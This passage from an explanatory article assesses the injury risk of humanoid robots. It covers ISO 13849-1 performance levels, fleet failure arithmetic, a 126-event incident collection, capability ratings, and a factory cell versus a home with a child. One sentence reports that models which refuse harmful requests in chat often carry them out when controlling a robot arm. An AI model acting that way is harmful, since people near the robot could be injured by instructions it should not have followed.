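| Network link | – | Higher | – | Lower with an intruder, higher with an honest operator | Wider, and adds spying | Unrepaired faults | Strong that flaws exist, none on injuries |
| Learned self-model | – | Lower after damage | Higher, if a damaged robot keeps working | – | – | Collisions with a changed body | Weak |
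| Lifelike face | – | – | Probably higher | Probably lower | Adds some persuasion | Confusion about the next movement | Mixed |

An owner can limit the rise in exposure by refusing the robot some jobs near people, with no change to the robot itself.

### Assessing a humanoid that might fall

Engineers have an established procedure for assessing a whole machine, which *IFA Report 2/2017e* describes in detail. The report is a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV) to ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels. It follows the standard's 2015 edition, which has since been replaced by a newer one. According to the component maker Phoenix Contact, the main changes in the newer edition include more detailed rules for judging whether people can avoid harm. As an example, the machine to be assessed could be a humanoid, weighing 70 kg and 1.7 m tall, that carries parts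 between shelves and workbenches while people walk about.

The assessor starts with the machine's limits, including its loads, floors, walking speed and working life. Pagliarani and colleagues would add the intended users, the kinds of contact allowed, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. The assessor must also consider foreseeable misuse. In this workshop, someone might hand the robot a load too heavy for it to balance, send it across a wet floor, or tape over a sensor that keeps stopping it. DGUV counts defeating a safeguard as foreseeable misuse, and its guide covers setting up, cleaning and repair as well as normal operation.

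The next step is to list the hazards. The robot may trip, slip, lose its balance as a load shifts, topple during an emergency stop, or kick someone while getting up. Someone may also trip over it once it is down. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the record of each hazard should include who or what it could harm, what triggers it, which signals would reveal it, and how severe the harm could be.

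The list of hazards grows with each new task. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to put a can on a table in a kindergarten. If the robot leaves the can 2 cm from the edge, a running child may bump the table and knock the can off, so the paper sets a minimum distance of 10 cm. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a language model looks for such hazards whenever the robot receives a command. It checks the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 combinations. Checking every command suits a robot whose tasks keep changing, although the model may miss the same dangers as a planner built on similar software.

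For each hazard, the assessor then answers three questions. The first is whether the injury would be slight, meaning that it normally heals, or serious, meaning that it is permanent or fatal. The second is whether people are near the hazard seldom and briefly, or often and for long periods. The third is whether they have some chance of avoiding harm or almost none. The answers determine the level that a *safety function* must reach, meaning anything the control system does to keep a particular risk down.

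| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, people seldom and briefly near | a | b |
| Slight injury, people often or long near | b | c |
| Serious injury, people seldom and briefly near | c | d |
| Serious injury, people often or long near | d | e |

David Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, applies this method to falling humanoids in Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026). He considers a robot of 30 kg or more that works close to people, so exposure is high, and someone with her back to the robot can hardly avoid being hit. In a controlled place with protective footwear, no children and no stairs, he accepts that the injury may be slight, which gives level c. In more complex places he rates the injury as serious, which gives level e. His company sells robot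 arms that compete with humanoids, but any assessor who gave the same three ratings would reach the same levels.

The slight-injury rating is hard to defend for the workshop robot. Safety shoes protect only the feet, and by the rod estimate the robot's head end would hit an adult standing close by at 2.6 m/s. If the injury is rated serious, preventing a fall requires level e, but level d is enough if people come near the robot no more than once every 15 minutes and spend no more than a twentieth of its operating time there.

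DGUV's guide also allows an assessor to lower the level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely. The assessor must support this with reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines. Little of either exists for humanoids, so their manufacturers can't yet justify the reduction.

Before relying on the control system, the designer should make the robot itself less dangerous, for instance by making it lighter or slower or by having it kneel when people approach. Guards and other safeguards come next, and warnings to users come last. The performance level applies only to the risk reduction left to the control system. If a fence keeps people out of reach of a fall, the critical safety function is the switch on the gate rather than the robot's balance.

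Finally, engineers verify that each function reaches its level. They estimate how often it will fail dangerously, based on the quality of its components, its backup channels, its self-tests and its protection against a single cause disabling several parts. They must also follow rules for the software and test the finished system. In the conventional Siemens emergency stop, the detecting part contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the logic 5.0 and the power switches 1.45. The total of about 7.4 is less than a tenth of the limit for level e.

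A balancing humanoid still lacks the last of these three figures. Ding and colleagues gave their G1 a laser-based obstacle stop but left it out of the safety calculation because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of other parts. A feature can therefore prevent many collisions without being counted in the assessment.

The missing figure is hard to obtain by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once per million hours, the limit for level d, takes about 3 million hours without a fall, or 1,500 robots each working 2,000 hours, about a full-time year. Level e would take ten times as many hours. A humanoid that fell once in 10,000 hours, or five working years, would seem steady to its owner but would just miss even level a.

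### From one robot to ten thousand

Even a tiny failure rate per robot adds up across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 20 million hours a year. The table shows how often, on average, one safety function could fail at the upper limit of each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours, upper limit | Failures per year in the fleet, up to |
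|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 2,000 |
| b | 10 | 200 |
| c | 3 | 60 |
| d | 1 | 20 |
| e | 0.1 | 2 |

A well-built function may fail much less often than its level allows. The conventional Siemens emergency stop, for example, would fail about once in seven years across such a fleet. For humanoids, the figures for levels d and e are hypothetical because nobody has shown that a balancing function reaches either level. The averages also don't reflect the risk from faults that every robot shares, which could cause many failures on the same day.

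A safety function can fail without injuring anyone. A broken emergency stop causes harm only if someone needs it before a self-test or a technician finds the fault. A robot that loses its balance falls at once, but it hurts someone only if they are in the way. Suppose the balancing function fails 20 times a year across a fleet, someone is within reach in 10% of cases, the robot hits half of those people, and a fifth of the blows cause serious injury. The fleet would then cause 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 serious injuries a year, or one every five years. If someone were within reach half the time, as in a busy home, it would cause one a year.

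The number of falls could also exceed 20, because a performance level covers only faults in the safety function. A robot can slip on soapy tiles or be knocked over by a dog while all its parts work as designed, and falls of that kind could easily outnumber falls from faults.

A level is also a poor guide to which of two robots is safer. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) notes that such frameworks mainly serve to check conformity and give no direct criteria for comparing robots. A 30 kg humanoid and a 90 kg one could both have a level d stop, but the heavier one would do far more damage if its stop failed.

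### A collection of 126 events

Accident data could replace some of these assumptions, but the largest collection described so far for humanoids does not contain rates. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) gathers 126 events in which a humanoid working near people departed from normal behaviour and a hazard followed. The events came from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Wen and a hired annotator labelled each event with the type of accident and the warning signs before it. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement may reflect their joint training and the annotator's use of Wen's manual.

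No single type of event dominated. Falls onto people made up 14.3% of the events (18) and blows from an arm or the torso 11.9% (15), too close to establish which is more common. Pinching during handovers, dropped objects, harm from tools and instability during shared carrying together made up 32%, so accidents involving the hands and what they hold outnumbered falls. In 6.3% of the events, the main problem was that the robot startled someone.

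The coders also found 241 warning signs. Balance problems, such as a foot slipping slightly, accounted for 29%, handling problems, such as a wavering grip, for 23%, perception problems for 18%, and human behaviour, such as suddenly reaching in, for 15%. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This supports the idea that risks combine and shows how little time a supervisor would have to step in.

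None of these percentages is an injury rate, because the paper does not count injuries and its collection does not include the hours the robots worked or the number of tasks they performed. If robots spend most of their time walking, falls could be common in the data even if each hour of walking is safer than each handover. Selection also distorts the shares, since people are more likely to film and post a dramatic fall than a pinched finger, and research papers cover the problems that researchers chose to study. The five platforms that Wen names do not include the Unitree G1, which was involved in most of the publicly recorded injuries.

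The collection also lacks uneventful wobbles, because the coders counted a deviation as a warning sign only if a hazard followed. That makes it impossible to calculate how often a wobble leads to an accident. Wen nevertheless proposes a formula for the probability of an accident:

P = (1 − e^(−1.2q)) / (1 + e^(−1.6(m − 2)))

m is the number of different types of warning sign, and q is how often signs occur within a time window. One slip of the foot gives a probability of 0.12, a second type of sign raises it to about 0.46, and a third to 0.81. In a simulation, the robot reacted once the probability exceeded 0.7 and avoided the fall. The formula sensibly makes a robot more cautious as problems accumulate. But Wen chose its form and constants as a heuristic and claims no experimental validation, so 0.81 does not mean that 81 in 100 such robots would fall on someone.

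### Why a more capable robot is not simply a more dangerous one

In *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator*, Jordan, Kraus and colleagues (2026) offer buyers a way to rate what a humanoid can do. They work at Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing engineering and automation. Their model divides a humanoid into 18 capabilities under four headings: mobility, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security. It rates each capability from 0 (absent or unable to adapt) to 4 (matching or exceeding a person's). The team drew loosely on the levels of automated driving, according to Fraunhofer HNFIZ, the group of research centres in Heilbronn where they developed the model.

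The team rates jobs on the same scale as robots. The most demanding capability under a heading sets the level for the whole heading, because a robot that sees perfectly but cannot grip a wet box cannot unload a truck. Unloading trucks requires level 3 for mobility and level 4 for every other heading, while feeding parts to a machine requires only level 2 throughout. When the team rated a Unitree G1, it found good progress in mobility but large gaps between what the robot can do and what industry needs. The robot comes with controllers for walking and balance, but buyers have to develop most useful applications themselves.

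The G1 can cause harm despite its low usefulness, as it did when it kicked an engineer. A danger rating would have to start with weight, speed, force and the people nearby. Jordan and colleagues leave figures such as payload to a separate evaluation, and their levels describe how well a robot copes with variety and uncertainty. A higher level can therefore reduce or increase danger. Better balance means fewer falls, but a robot that handles doors and drawers better can also reach whatever is behind them. The safety and security score comes closest to a danger rating, but it describes the robot's protection and not the size of the hazard, so a light robot with poor protection may be less dangerous than a heavy one with good protection.

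Fraunhofer IPA (2026) also offers a separate benchmark, in which its staff test humanoids as an independent third party. The announcement, *Fraunhofer IPA develops standardized analyses for application relevant criteria of humanoid robots*, gives ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as examples of the standards used for functional safety. The benchmark is more relevant to injuries than the capability rating is. However, the first part of ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as Brandt points out, so a humanoid could meet the limits for its arms and still fall on someone.

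### What each method misses

No method covers the whole risk, and deliberate misuse and software updates are difficult for all of them.

| Method | Main strength | Deliberate misuse | Behaviour after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery assessment | Blows, crushing and faulty safety functions | Covers predictable shortcuts, but few attacks | Needs repeating if the change matters |
| Capability rating | Matching a robot to a job | Covers intruders, but not a malicious owner | May be out of date |
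| Semantic-safety test | Judgement about objects and people | Covers harmful requests, but not how often people make them | Applies only to the version tested |
| Incident records | Harm that nobody predicted | Appears only after someone has tried it and somebody has reported it | Can reveal a bad update if reports name the version |

Machinery assessors look for causes of harm such as wear, mistakes and impatience, and they assume the user wants to avoid injury. Someone who wants to hurt another person will look for an act the assessor left out. The 2015 edition gives unlikely events less weight, which makes little sense here because an attacker can cause them on purpose. Phoenix Contact reports that the newer edition considers how cybersecurity affects safety functions. That should help against intruders, but not against an owner who logs in with the correct password and gives harmful instructions.

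Semantic-safety tests include harmful instructions, but many use text or pictures, and models that refuse a request in chat often carry it out when they control a robot arm. *Physical AI* treats results for learned models, semantic guardrails and control methods as evidence about components. Showing that a robot conforms to a standard still requires assessing the complete robot under its operating conditions.

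Software updates make it hard to accumulate evidence. If the manufacturer of 10,000 robots released new balancing software every month, each version would run for about 1.7 million hours across the fleet before the next replaced it. Even with no falls, that would be too few hours to demonstrate level d. The manufacturer could count the hours from earlier versions, but only by assuming that the new version is no worse, which is what the test was meant to establish.

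Machinery law already covers hardware changes. In Germany, according to DGUV, if the owner modifies a machine older than the European rules, somebody must decide whether the change is essential. If it is, the machine must meet the requirements for a new one. A robot would need the same decision after each update. A fix to the battery display would pass easily, but a new planning layer would not.

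Results from one humanoid also transfer poorly to another. Wen (2026), in *Human-Humanoid Collaboration and Ergonomic Risk*, compared six humanoid models using public pictures and videos. Key proportions, such as arm length relative to height, varied by about 10 to 15%, compared with 3 to 5% among people. A walkway wide enough for one robot's arms may therefore be too narrow for another robot of the same height.

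### The same robot in a factory cell and in a home

Suppose the 70 kg humanoid works in a fenced factory cell and an identical one works in a home with a four-year-old girl. Both start with weak arms, simple grippers and stored movements. In the cell, opening the gate cuts the robot's power. The robot may then collapse, so the gate must be far enough away that nobody can reach the robot before it lands. The fence therefore makes a conventional power cut usable again, and engineers can rate the gate switch by established methods. A fall could cause serious injury and would be hard to avoid, but a technician enters rarely and briefly, so the gate function needs performance level d.

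The home has no fence to separate the child from the robot. A falling robot would injure her seriously, she is often nearby, and she can hardly avoid it. Preventing the fall would require level e, which nobody can currently verify. The table adds the other capabilities one at a time, keeping those already added.

| Capability added | Fenced cell | Home with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arms | May need a stronger fence, since heavy parts could fly further | She cannot push the arm away if it traps her |
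| Touch-sensing skin | Mostly protects parts and the robot | Shortens clamping, but does not prevent a fall or the first blow |
| Dexterous hands | Dropped tools stay inside | The robot can open bottles, doors and gas taps |
| Planning software | Mistakes spoil parts, and the cell holds few dangerous objects | The robot can combine household objects in ways that nobody listed, perhaps at her request |
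| Network link | An intruder can halt or damage production, but cannot override a hard-wired gate | A stranger could watch her, talk to her and use the hands |
| Learned self-model | Keeps a worn arm accurate | May keep a damaged robot working near her |
| Friendly face | Almost no effect | She may come closer and do what the robot suggests |

Exposure accounts for much of the difference. If a technician spends ten minutes of a 40-hour week in the cell, people are inside for 0.4% of the robot's working time. If the child is within reach for 10% of the same hours, her exposure is 24 times as high, even without counting the technician's power cut.

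In the home, planning software appears to add a great deal of risk because the robot already has dexterous hands. If the software came first, it would add much less, and adding the hands would account for the large increase. Since neither order is more correct, an assessor should rate the two capabilities together. In the cell, the order hardly matters because the fence limits what the robot can reach. Somebody still has to check what goes into the cell, because the robot could combine items dangerously, such as a drum of solvent and a welding torch.

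DGUV's guide includes a check on whether the designer has considered what could happen if people use a professional machine outside industry. A manufacturer that sold the factory robot to the family would have to start the assessment again, because the fence, the trained technician and the power cut-off would all be gone. The parents can restore some protection without removing any of the robot's capabilities. For example, locking the medicine box and keeping the key out of the robot's reach prevents one harmful use of its hands and planner, whoever gives the instruction.
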